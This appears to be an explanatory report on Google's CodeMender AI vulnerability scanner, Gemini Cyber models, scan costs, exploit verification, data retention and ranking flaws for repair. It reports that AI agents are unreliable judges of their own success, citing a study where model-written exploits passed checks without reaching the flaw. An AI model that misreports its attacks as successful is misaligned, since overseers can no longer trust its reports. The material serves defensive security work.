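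Google's launch description fits the checkout better, because it listed internet-facing applications, customer-facing services and login code among the systems for deep analysis. The shop would do best to use the criteria to rank its programs, with the label-printing program first and the checkout close behind.

### Why repeated calls help

A conventional scanner is deterministic, so it gives the same result each time it checks the same code. AI models are probabilistic, a distinction that Google draws in guidance covered by IT Brief Australia. A model may miss a flaw on one call and find it on the next. If each call finds the flaw with probability *p*, and the calls are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* calls finds it is:

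1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the agent calls the model five times. Each call misses the flaw with probability 0.7, so all five miss it with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17. The chance of finding it is about 83%, up from 30% with one call. Each extra call adds less than the one before, so the second raises the chance by 21 percentage points and the fifth by about 7.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws on about 5% of single tries, but repeated tries found new flaws in more than a third of projects, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*. If the tries were independent, eight per project would be enough to exceed a third.

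In practice, calls to the same model are not independent, because the model has the same training each time and tends to notice and overlook the same things. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, warned that basic models can get stuck in a loop, repeatedly reporting one issue while missing critical ones.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model finds a third of all flaws 90% of the time and never finds the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, but five calls would find only 33% of the flaws, far below the 83% that the formula gives. Adding a second model that is equally good at a different third would help much more than calling the first one again, because one call to each would find 60%. A second model that misses the same flaws as the first would find almost nothing new.

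The best argument for using several models is that, according to Google, they differ in how well they handle application logic, cloud settings, compiled programs without source code, and judging whether an attacker can exploit a flaw. Clemens Viernickel, the Google Cloud product director, told analysts it was "pretty obvious" that different models are strongest at different kinds of flaw, Constellation Research reported. But customers can so far choose only Gemini models in CodeMender, and models from one company probably miss more of the same flaws than models from different companies do.

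Developers can also get more varied output from one model by raising a setting called *temperature*. Mandiant does this in its flaw-finding tool, the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, when judging suspected flaws but not in the initial search. Several agents assess each suspected flaw, and another agent combines their verdicts, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026).

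Repetition also produces more false positives. If a model wrongly flags a harmless piece of code on 10% of calls, five independent calls will flag it at least once 41% of the time. Somebody then has to check the flagged code. Mandiant's tool produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. When the agents confirm a finding, consultants have to reproduce it before it counts.

### The July tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

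Google built Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber by training its small 3.5 Flash model further on security work, and has released it only to approved users. Popa and Flynn argued that a cheap model suits code scanning because the low price lets an agent call it many times and follow more of the paths data can take through a program.

In a test on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, each model had a fixed number of calls. 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed issues, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The Cyber model's 55 included 10 that neither of the others found.

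These results also support using more than one model. Ten of the Cyber model's issues were unique to it, so it shared at most 45 with the ordinary 3.5 Flash. The ordinary model found 47, so although it is the weaker of two closely related models, it found at least two issues that the Cyber model missed.

The comparison with Anthropic is less informative because Opus 4.6 was not Anthropic's newest model. In a related test on proposed changes to Chrome, Google left out later competing models because their safety restrictions blocked the work. Those restrictions are a drawback for a defender who needs a scan, but they do not show that the models are worse at finding flaws. In the V8 test, Google gave each model the same number of calls, not the same budget, so the result does not show which model finds the most flaws per dollar.

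Unlike public benchmarks, the Chrome test used flaws that Google had not disclosed, so no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Mandiant wrote its own deliberately flawed programs for the same reason.

Google reported that 3.5 Flash Cyber was competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, a benchmark of hundreds of real flaws. It labeled the scores "pass@1", which normally means a system gets one attempt at each task. Here, an attempt meant one final report, and CodeMender could call the model up to five times to produce it.

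In the ideal case above, five calls would turn a 30% score into 83%. CodeMender's CyberGym result allowed up to five calls, so comparing it with another model's single-call score is misleading. A comparison at equal cost would be fair, and a cheap model with five calls might well beat an expensive one with a single call. But Google took its competitors' scores from their own reports, and they may have used different tools, numbers of calls and budgets.

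### Newer models

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber followed on September 2. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that it scored 86.2% on CyberGym, compared with 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 77.5% for Google's July model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. The lead over GPT-5.5 Cyber is too small to mean much, but the improvement over 3.5 Flash Cyber is substantial.

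CyberGym covers only C and C++, so it is a poor guide for a company that writes mostly Java or Python. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* therefore added an internal test with complex codebases in 20 programming languages. Zeeb reports scores of 71.0% for 3.8 Flash Cyber, 58.9% for the ordinary 3.7 Flash and 46.6% for 3.5 Flash Cyber. By August, ordinary customers could use 3.7 Flash, which did better on this test than 3.5 Flash Cyber, the restricted model Google had introduced in July.

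Wiz also tested 3.8 Flash Cyber on simulated attacks. Wiz reported that the model's *recall*, the share of real flaws it finds, was 7.5% to 9.7% higher than that of other leading models, at 19% to 43% of their cost.

The Gemini 4 models have done better, though mostly on a different benchmark. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find flaws in real software, Google DeepMind lists 83.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 88.2% for Carbon and 90.5% for Neon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 88.3%. Google tested Carbon without its usual safety restrictions, as Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) noted, so customers using the ordinary version may get weaker results. Cyber Security 360's *Gemini 4 Carbon, Google porta gli agenti AI nella caccia alle falle* cautioned that such percentages do not measure the share of real systems a model would protect.

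Wiz also used Argon to find a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Earlier frontier models had missed the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), but Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed it. This suggests that a clean scan goes out of date even if nobody changes the code, so a company that scanned its checkout service in July has good reason to scan it again with a newer model.

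There is less evidence from outside Google. Ivan Fontarensky, a technology chief at the defense and security company Thales, said in November that an early evaluation of CodeMender showed the "potential" to cut the time needed to discover flaws by more than 95%. That figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show how many flaws CodeMender might miss.

### What a scan costs

Google charges for both the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists introductory prices of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for CodeMender when it runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash. Those prices double on January 1, 2027. The newer 3.8 Flash has the same introductory prices.

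Stronger models generally cost more, but a higher price does not guarantee a better search. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives Neon's price as $3 for input and $15 for output. Carbon's price rose from $2 for input and $10 for output to $4 and $20 on December 1, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *Gemini 4 Neon*. Neon is now cheaper than Carbon, and it scored slightly higher on SEC-bench Pro.

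Suppose the shop has 500,000 lines of code at about 10 tokens per line, or 5 million tokens. An agent rereads files as it follows leads, so assume that one pass reads everything four times, for 20 million input tokens, and writes 1 million output tokens of reasoning and reports. One pass would cost $18.75 with Gemini 3.7 Flash ($15 for input and $3.75 for output) and $100 with Carbon ($80 for input and $20 for output).

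The table assumes that CodeMender would charge Carbon's ordinary price, as it does for 3.7 Flash.

| Plan | Cost in December 2026 | Cost from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One 3.7 Flash pass over all the code | $18.75 | $37.50 |
| Five 3.7 Flash passes over all the code | $93.75 | $187.50 |
| Five 3.7 Flash passes over all the code, and five Carbon passes over the riskiest tenth | $143.75 | $237.50 |
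| Five Carbon passes over all the code | $500.00 | $500.00 |

In December, the two-level plan costs less than a third as much as using Carbon for everything, and from January it costs a little under half as much. Adding another company's model would raise the bill again. Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4. If CodeMender supported those models, one pass over the shop's code would cost $40 with Sol or $80 with Opus for input alone.

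Actual costs could differ considerably from these estimates. Google discounts Carbon's input by 95% when the model rereads text stored from an earlier request, a technique called *caching*. If three of the four readings came from the cache, a Carbon pass would cost $43 instead of $100.

Google also counts Neon's reasoning as output, so longer reasoning raises the cost even if the report is short. Google acknowledges that 3.8 Flash may use more tokens on hard tasks, and Zeeb cites an estimate of about 30% more output per task than before.

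Token prices are therefore only a rough guide to what a job costs. Neon's are 25% lower than Carbon's, but its average cost per task was only 17% lower, at $6.44 against $7.76, when the testing company Artificial Analysis measured both on general tasks rather than code scans. Google's argument that its Cyber models are economical is harder for customers to check, because Google has not published their prices. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* pointed this out in July, and Zeeb found the same for 3.8 Flash Cyber in September.

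For a company as small as the shop, staff time probably costs more than tokens. If the two-level plan produced 40 findings and a developer spent half an hour checking each one, the wages for those 20 hours would be far more than $143.75. Google Cloud gives this as a reason to choose carefully what to scan, so that the findings do not overwhelm the people who sort them.

### How Google scans its own code

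Token costs matter more for a codebase as large as Google's. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) describes a system that scans every change to the hundreds of millions of lines of code that Google deploys on its infrastructure. At the shop's rates, a single 3.7 Flash pass over 300 million lines would cost $11,250, and five Carbon passes would cost $300,000. Google does not pay its own list prices, but it still has to provide the computing power.

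Scanning each code change as developers make it costs much less than repeatedly scanning all the code. If the shop changed 1% of its code each day, scanning that day's changes once with 3.7 Flash would cost about 19 cents. It would also catch a flaw before the code went live, when no attacker could use it. Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, both senior Google engineers, reported that their system stops hundreds of vulnerabilities a month from reaching Google's codebase or live systems. That total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many others got through.

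CodeMender's customers can do something similar by scanning only a proposed change. By November they could also limit a scan to one folder or to the files changed since the last scan, Help Net Security reported. The saving comes with a risk of missing flaws, because a change in one file can create a flaw in another. Suppose several of the shop's pages rely on a shared file to check who owns a document, and a developer removes that check. The pages have not changed, so a scan has to trace the connection from the shared file to the pages to find that strangers can now open other people's documents.

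Scanning only changed code also misses old flaws, so a company still needs an occasional deep scan of existing code. Google tests security-critical libraries and infrastructure first, then the open-source software it owns, according to a Google white paper on its defenses against AI-driven attacks. It also scans the finished programs it releases to customers and the code and firmware it gets from contractors. Google treats computing power as limited. In an account of its own scanning work, Google Cloud listed token budgets among the things that made the job easier, along with access to the code and maps of how components depend on each other.

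## How CodeMender finds a flaw and proves it is real

A deep scan produces suspected flaws, some of which may not be real. CodeMender can do part of the checking itself by building the program and attacking it.

### Where the work happens

CodeMender has two parts, an agent and a client. The agent, which Google Cloud describes as a system of several agents, runs on Google's servers and does the reasoning. Developers install the client, which reads files, compiles code, and runs tests and exploits on the customer's own machines. Google Cloud promises that builds and exploits never run on Google's infrastructure.

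During a session, the agent requests a file and the client returns the relevant part. The agent may then request another file or have the client run a command and return the output. The client also keeps a small database on the developer's machine, so the developer can resume an interrupted session from its last checkpoint, according to Google Cloud's *Manage sessions and export reports*.

With this arrangement, customers can avoid uploading a whole repository, but they need to provide a machine that can build and run their program. This can be difficult for a large or old system.

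### Finding a suspected flaw

The maker of the invoicing program can scan its code with the command `cm find`. By default, CodeMender examines the code file by file, working on several files at once. A faster option covers all the code in a single session. In August, Google Cloud's *Scan and verify code vulnerabilities* recommended scanning 10 to 50 files at a time, so a program with 600 files would have needed 12 to 60 scans. By November, Google Cloud had removed that advice from its instructions.

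CodeMender looks for memory errors, weak cryptography, insecure handling of data, and injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a command. According to Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI*, it skips any file whose extension is not on a list, as well as folders such as "vendor" and "node_modules", where developers usually keep other people's code. By default it reads Terraform files, which describe cloud systems, but not shell scripts. Customers can change these settings, but if they don't, a report with no findings doesn't cover the skipped files.

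Google Cloud's *Import third-party security findings* lists the fields of a finding. For the invoicing flaw, they might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| File | src/invoices/view.py |
| Lines | 88 to 93 |
| Code | The lines that load an invoice by its number |
| Title | Missing ownership check |
| Message | Any logged-in customer can open any other customer's invoice |
| Weakness type | CWE-639 |
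| Severity | High |

CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of kinds of flaw. The severity is High rather than Critical because the thief needs a customer account. CodeMender uses Critical only for flaws that have very serious consequences and that an attacker can exploit without a precondition like this.

### Building and running the exploit

The developer then runs `cm verify` on the finding. The client builds the program, and the agent writes a proof-of-concept exploit, which the client runs in a sandbox. For the invoicing flaw, the exploit could create two test customers, put a distinctive phrase in the second customer's invoice, and try to read that invoice while logged in as the first. If the exploit can read the phrase, the ownership check is missing.

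The build can fail before any of this happens because the sandbox blocks internet access by default. A program that downloads components while it builds won't compile unless the developer fetches them beforehand or allows the connection.

After the agent finishes, CodeMender normally runs the exploit script again, a useful precaution because a model can be wrong about whether its own attack worked. *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on a tool that writes web exploits, describes agents as unreliable judges of their own success. Its tool independently checks the effects on the running program.

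Customers can skip the second run for findings the agent is highly confident in. In August, the same option skipped the exploit altogether and verified a finding only by analyzing the code. A "verified" finding from August may therefore rest on much weaker evidence than one from November.

### Confirmed, dismissed or still open

If the exploit succeeds, CodeMender counts the flaw as verified. The developer can then ask for a patch, which CodeMender tests partly by rerunning the exploit, according to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*.

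Each finding also has one of four states. New findings are OPEN. They become FIXED after a successful patch, DISMISSED if CodeMender sets them aside, and REOPENED if a later scan detects them again. None of these states means "confirmed", and CodeMender's reports show the verification result separately.

The DISMISSED state is the most likely to mislead because it includes findings that CodeMender could not confirm as exploitable with enough confidence, along with false positives and flaws that have already been fixed. A dismissed finding disappears from the list of open findings, though the developer can run `cm verify` on it again. By comparison, Help Net Security reported that Mandiant's flaw-finding tool has a separate category for findings that its agents have disproven. CodeMender customers should therefore review dismissed findings, at least for their most sensitive code.

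### Why success is better evidence than failure

A working exploit is strong evidence because it demonstrates the harm directly. If one test customer can read another's invoice, the flaw is real even if the agent explained its cause incorrectly. An exploit may fail because the flaw doesn't exist, or because the agent misunderstood the code, set up the program incorrectly or gave up too soon. The model's safety restrictions can also block the work, and Google Cloud says verification works best with a cyber model, which only approved customers can use.

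Google Cloud's documentation does not give a success rate for `cm verify`, but researchers have measured similar agents. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 100 came from a Google program that pays researchers to demonstrate working exploits, so every flaw was real. The agent also received the patch for each flaw, which showed it where to look. Even with that help, it reproduced only 56 flaws in one run and a total of 64 after repeated runs.

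The kernel is unusually difficult to attack. The agent used GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But `cm verify` usually has no patch to guide it.

The 56% figure can illustrate how much a successful or failed exploit should change a developer's confidence that a flaw is real. Suppose CodeMender checks 100 findings, of which 50 are real flaws and 50 are false positives. Its exploits work on 28 of the real flaws (56%), and it mistakenly reports success on one false positive.

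| | Real flaws | False positives | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit succeeds | 28 | 1 | 97% |
| Exploit fails | 22 | 49 | 31% |

Before the exploit test, each finding has a 50% chance of being real. A working exploit raises that to 97%, but a failed attempt lowers it only to 31%, so a team that discarded every finding without a working exploit would miss 22 real flaws.

The 97% figure depends on a reliable test for success. In *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote exploits for 20 known flaws in Java programs. In 116 of 338 runs, the exploit passed the system's own checks, which included printing a success message. The researchers then traced which code had run and found that only 65 of those 116 exploits had reached the flaw.

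The study shows that an exploit can appear to work without using the flaw it targets. It does not measure how often an agent "proves" a false positive, because all the flaws it tested were real. If CodeMender did so for 10 of the 50 false positives in the example, only 28 of the 38 flaws it "proved" (74%) would be real.

In August, Google's instructions for `cm verify` described it as "eliminating false positives". By November, Google had softened the instructions to say it would "reduce" them, but still promised on the product page to eliminate them.

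### Flaws that are hard to prove

The right test for success depends on the flaw. *ReproBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 known flaws in internet-connected devices, uses a different sign of success for each of three kinds:

- *Buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data: the program crashes.
- *Command injection*: the attacker's command has a visible effect, such as creating a file.
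- *Authentication bypass*: someone gets in without logging in.

Crashes are the easiest of these to recognize. Many other attacks leave the program running normally, according to *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026). An attacker who gets past a login check can look like an ordinary user, and a database can leak information in a response that looks normal. The invoicing flaw is also hard to recognize because the program displays the invoice correctly, but to the wrong person. To recognize the attack, the agent needs the rules for who is allowed to see what. Developers can describe such rules when they run `cm verify`.

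Some flaws appear only under particular conditions. A *race condition*, for example, causes a fault only when two operations happen in a certain order, so an exploit may fail many times before it works. Pu and colleagues give race conditions as one reason kernel flaws are hard to reproduce.

A real flaw can also fail verification because of the hardware used for the test. Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, became public on November 17, 2026. It affects only servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors, and only after the program has used the faulty function about 10,000 times, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A developer who tried to verify it on a Mac with an Apple processor, which CodeMender supports, would have seen the exploit fail every time, even if the company's servers were vulnerable.

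The sandbox creates similar gaps. It has no internet access, so an exploit cannot test how the online shop's checkout exchanges messages with its real payment company. Weak encryption may also be a real flaw even if breaking it would take far longer than anyone would let a test run.

### When time runs out

Verification has no time limit by default, but customers can set one, such as 15 or 30 minutes. If time runs out before CodeMender confirms the flaw, the finding stays OPEN and the command exits with code 50, which automated systems can read.

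In the kernel study, successful runs took 12 minutes on average, but the longest took 34. A 30-minute limit would have cut off at least that run and left a real flaw unconfirmed. Companies still have a good reason to set a limit, because failed runs averaged 29 minutes and cost more than twice as much as successful ones ($5.96 compared with $2.49).

An OPEN finding is still visible. If the agent had finished without enough confidence to confirm the flaw, CodeMender could have dismissed the finding, and the developer might never have looked at it again. The larger danger with a time limit is that a company's automated system might treat any result other than a confirmed flaw as a pass. Status 50 should prompt a longer run, a different model or human review.

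`cm find` can also have a time limit. When time runs out, CodeMender saves the results it has completed, so a short list of findings may mean the scan ended early.

### Supported languages

By November, CodeMender supported these languages by default, according to Google Cloud:

- C and C++
- C# and .NET
- Go
- Java
- JavaScript and TypeScript
- Kotlin
- PHP
- Python
- Ruby
- Rust

C#, Kotlin and PHP were not on Google Cloud's list of languages in August. Customers can add other languages, such as Swift or Scala, by entering their file extensions in the settings. Google Cloud says CodeMender can generally handle any non-proprietary language that the underlying model supports.

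Google Cloud says it "doesn't publish formal per-language evaluations" of CodeMender. The default languages are those for which Google has the most benchmark coverage, and it warns that results in others will vary. Google's internal test of 3.8 Flash Cyber gives one score for 20 languages together, so a company that writes mostly Kotlin can learn very little from it. That company could run CodeMender on old versions of its own programs and count how many of the since-fixed flaws it finds.

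### What code leaves the customer's machine

The client sends Google file contents or snippets, details of suspected flaws, proposed patches and the output of commands. Google Cloud says that the client never uploads whole repositories and that Google does not train its models on customers' code.

The product page goes further and tells customers to "keep source code in your environment". That is misleading because the model runs on Google's servers and can analyze only the code it receives. A deep scan of every file therefore probably sends Google much of the codebase, one piece at a time. A company that must keep all its source code on its own network cannot use CodeMender as Google describes it.

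By default, the client also sends usage data, including the user's account ID, the number of lines scanned and the number of findings at each severity. The data does not include code, file names or the findings themselves, and customers can turn this reporting off.

### "Zero retention" and seven days

Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised "zero retention of source code data" when the preview opened in July, but Google Cloud's CodeMender overview says Google keeps session data, including code snippets, for up to seven days.

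Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* mostly reconciles the two. During a scan, Google stores the code in encrypted form so that the customer can resume after an interruption. When the session ends, Google deletes the code within seconds and keeps only the rest of the session record until the seven days are up. "Zero retention" therefore reasonably describes a finished session, but not one that is still running or paused.

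Suppose the invoicing program's maker starts a scan on Monday morning. If the scan finishes at noon, Google deletes the code from the session then. If a developer's laptop loses its connection and nobody resumes or deletes the session, the code can stay on Google's servers until the following Monday.

Google's general rules for its AI models allow other copies. The longest periods for keeping them are in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, which covers monitoring for abuse.

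| What Google may keep | Maximum time | How a customer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Code in an unfinished session | 7 days from the start | Finish or delete the session |
| Cached model inputs and outputs | 24 hours | Turn off caching |
| Prompts and responses for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a restricted model | 30 days, inside the customer's own cloud environment | Use another model |
| Prompts that Google's automated checks flag as suspicious | 90 days | Have a negotiated Google Cloud Master Agreement, which brings an exemption by default |

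Google Cloud lists no exemption for CodeMender, so these general rules probably apply to it. The last row matters most for a small company, which is likely to have accepted Google's standard online terms. Authorized Google employees may read flagged prompts, even though the CodeMender overview says no Google engineers can read customer data in the production environment. An automated check also seems more likely to flag requests to write exploits than most other requests.

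## Deciding which flaws to fix first

After scanning its code and confirming some of the findings, a company usually has more flaws than its developers can fix at once. Attackers will ignore most of them. Microsoft found evidence of attacks for only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999, according to Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*. A ranking is a guess at which flaws attackers will use and which of those would do the company the most damage.

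### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a *base score* from 0 to 10 for technical severity. The score depends partly on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and how much harm a successful attack would do. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 4.0 to 6.9 as medium.

A flaw's CVSS base score is the same on a public payment server as on a machine with no network connection. Companies can adjust the score for their own environment, but most don't, because they have to enter the information by hand, according to Wiz's *Vulnerability Prioritization*. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, advises against ranking flaws by base score alone.

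*99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (Heaton, 2026) compared 400,837 public flaws with a list of those that attackers are known to have used. Of the 54,012 critical flaws, which have a score of at least 9.0, 626 (1.2%) were on the list. The score is still somewhat informative, since critical flaws made up 13% of the total but 36% of the exploited ones, making them almost three times as likely as the average flaw to be exploited.

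Attackers also exploit flaws with low scores. A company that patched only flaws scoring 7.0 or higher would have skipped 188 of the 1,733 exploited flaws. Heaton used current scores, which tend to be higher than the original ones, so the same rule would probably have missed more if applied on the day each flaw was published.

### Forecasts and known attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published CVE within the next 30 days. If 1,000 flaws each have an EPSS score of 2%, and the estimates are accurate, attackers should exploit about 20 of them in that time. The estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it does not show whether the online shop's own copy of a program is at risk. According to *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits*, a study with an introduction by EPSS's creator, Jay Jacobs, EPSS gives very low scores to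 some flaws that attackers later exploit and very high scores to some that they don't.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA set it up in 2021, partly because CVSS base scores don't reflect whether anyone is using a flaw, according to its *BOD 22-01*. A flaw qualifies only if there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof-of-concept exploit is not enough, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*.

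A KEV listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes only after attackers have exploited the flaw. The catalogue is also far from complete. It had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. VulnCheck counted 1,379 flaws that attackers first exploited in the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026, about three quarters of the number CISA has listed in five years. CISA's stricter standard of evidence may explain part of the gap.

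Even a short list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited can be more than many organizations manage to fix. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

EPSS and KEV are also of limited use to CodeMender's customers because they cover only flaws with CVEs. The code-hosting company GitLab offers a tool that puts KEV flaws first, then sorts by EPSS score and then by severity. It leaves out flaws in a customer's own code because those records don't exist for them. If CodeMender finds a missing check in the shop's checkout service, neither EPSS nor KEV can help rank it.

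### What Wiz adds

AI Threat Defense sends findings to Wiz, wherever the customer ran the scan, and Wiz adds what it knows about the customer's own systems. Four facts do most of the work:

- **Whether the code is running.** Wiz's optional sensor checks whether a machine has loaded the vulnerable component or merely has it installed. Wiz lowers the priority of dormant components.
- **Whether an attacker can reach it from the internet.** Wiz takes firewalls and other network controls into account.
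- **What lies behind it.** A flaw moves up if the machine can open sensitive data or act with administrator rights.
- **Whether a simulated attack succeeded.** The Red Agent can probe the live site to test the route.

The second of these matters because an attacker who can reach a flaw may have little else to overcome. The security company Rapid7 found that of 43 high-severity and critical flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

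The US government now uses a similar method. On June 10, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing flaws based on four facts: whether the public can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. If all four answers are the worst possible, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check for intruders. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and some flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade.

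At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Agencies must meet the deadlines from December 7, and FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its matching rules. CISA assesses how much control an attacker gains over the vulnerable machine, and Wiz also considers which other systems an attacker could reach from it.

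### Four flaws in two orders

Suppose the online shop has the four flaws below, listed by CVSS score. The first three are in third-party software, and the last is in the shop's own code.

| Flaw | CVSS score | Running? | Reachable from the internet? | What lies behind it | Simulated attack | Rank by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File converter on the archive server lets an attacker run commands | 9.8 | No | No | Old product photos | Could not reach it | 4 |
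| Staff wiki lets a logged-in user run commands | 8.8 | Yes | No, office network only | Passwords for the shop's cloud accounts | Could not reach it | 2 |
| Product search crashes on a malformed request | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Nothing sensitive | Not tried, to avoid an outage | 3 |
| Parcel-tracking page fetches any web address a visitor enters | 5.3 | Yes | Yes | An account that can read every invoice | Succeeded | 1 |

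The tracking page scores 5.3 because the flaw by itself leaks a little information and changes nothing. The score doesn't take into account the account behind the page. In the simulated attack, the Red Agent enters the address of an internal service that issues temporary credentials, gets the backup account's credentials, and opens an invoice. A stranger could do the same today, so this flaw moves from last to first in the repair order.

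An attacker took a similar route into the bank Capital One in 2019. A badly configured firewall let the attacker make a server fetch temporary credentials for an account with too many permissions. Wiz points out that a team looking only for high CVSS scores would have missed this route.

The file converter drops from first to last in the ranking because nothing here has loaded the component and nobody outside can connect to the machine. The same flaw would be disastrous on a busy public server.

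The middle two flaws, in the wiki and the search page, are harder to rank. The wiki stays second because anyone who gets into the office network could use it to take over the shop's cloud accounts, whereas the search flaw can only cause an outage. In the week before Christmas, the shop might reasonably fix the search page first. Wiz's guide explains whether each fact raises or lowers a flaw's rank, but not by how much, so a customer should check that the resulting order reflects its own priorities.

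The example shows why context can improve a ranking, but not how often it does. Google's announcement and the guides from Google Cloud and Wiz give no figure comparable to Heaton's 1.2% for the flaws that Wiz ranks highest.

### What Google knows about attackers

Google could improve the order further by using what it knows about attacks in progress. ITPro reported that GTIG rates about 3% of disclosed flaws as high-risk, but that these made up 53% of the flaws GTIG saw attackers exploit in the first eight months of 2026. GTIG's ratings picked out exploited flaws much better than CVSS did in Heaton's data, though the comparison overstates GTIG's advantage if its analysts raised some ratings after seeing the attacks.

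The documentation shows that some threat information enters Wiz automatically. Wiz takes in the KEV catalogue and combines it with facts such as internet access and privileged keys. It also uses its own researchers' findings to help map exposed systems, according to Google Cloud's *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz*. If Google Cloud detects suspicious activity on a machine, Wiz can show it on the graph beside the machine's flaws, but this requires the Premium tier of Google Cloud's Security Command Center.

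Google's own threat intelligence seems to affect the order of repairs much less. Wiz had earlier promised a "soon-to-be launched" connection to Google Threat Intelligence, the product through which Google sells what GTIG and Mandiant know about attackers. On July 7, DeBlois and Weiss (2026) wrote in *Drive proactive security, prioritize risks with Google Threat Intelligence and Wiz ASM* that the two companies' teams had "begun" to connect it with Wiz's data on exposed systems. The automatic link, which would pick out the exposures that attackers are currently using, was not yet available.

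Help Net Security reported that by November, Google was using this intelligence to start automated searches for intruders. Those searches help a company catch an attack, but they don't help developers decide which flaw to repair next. In Google Cloud's guide, Mandiant's data likewise comes in only at the monitoring stage. Until the intelligence is fully linked to the ranking, a customer's analysts can look up which flaws attackers are using and move them up the list themselves. The input shown to work without analysts is the KEV catalogue, which is public and equally available to Google's competitors.

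### What Mandiant's consultants do

At this stage, Mandiant's "expertise" is mostly advice from people, though Google's announcement places it alongside the scanning and ranking technology, which could suggest that it is built into the software. Besides the plans for surges and old products, Google Cloud's *Outpace adversaries in the AI era* offers Mandiant experts' help in installing AI-written patches without overwhelming a customer's engineers.

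A surge plan matters because a ranking is of limited use when twenty flaws reach the top at once. In April, deSouza recommended emergency procedures that include temporary measures, such as cutting off public access to a system while staff test the permanent fix. Companies should also have a second way to do their most critical work, built on different technology. The shop might have a backup payment service, for example, so that it can take the checkout offline without losing every sale.

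Retiring a product removes its known flaws along with those nobody has found yet. Computer Weekly's *Flaws in Google and Microsoft products added to Cisa catalogue* reports that CISA added a Microsoft flaw from 2008 to the KEV catalogue in February 2026, which suggests that attackers still find it on outdated systems. Repairing such a system one flaw at a time may cost more than replacing it, and its maker may no longer supply patches. But someone has to find out which employees still depend on the product and move them to another, and a consultant could reasonably do this.

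### When to fix without proof

Google Cloud advises customers to skip building a proof-of-concept exploit if it would take longer than a low-risk fix. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being real, an exploit would take three hours to build, and a fix would take one. Building the exploit first would take an average of 3.5 hours, since half the time the flaw would be real and still need the fix, while fixing it immediately would take one hour.

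The most dangerous flaw need not always be fixed first. If a shop can repair a flaw in its search page in ten minutes, but a more dangerous one in its wiki would take two days, it makes sense to repair the search page first.

The advice applies only when the fix is low-risk, because an unnecessary change can cause a regression and CodeMender has no exploit to rerun against the patch. An unproven finding can justify adding a missing ownership check to one page, but not rewriting the login system.

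### Where the ranking can fail

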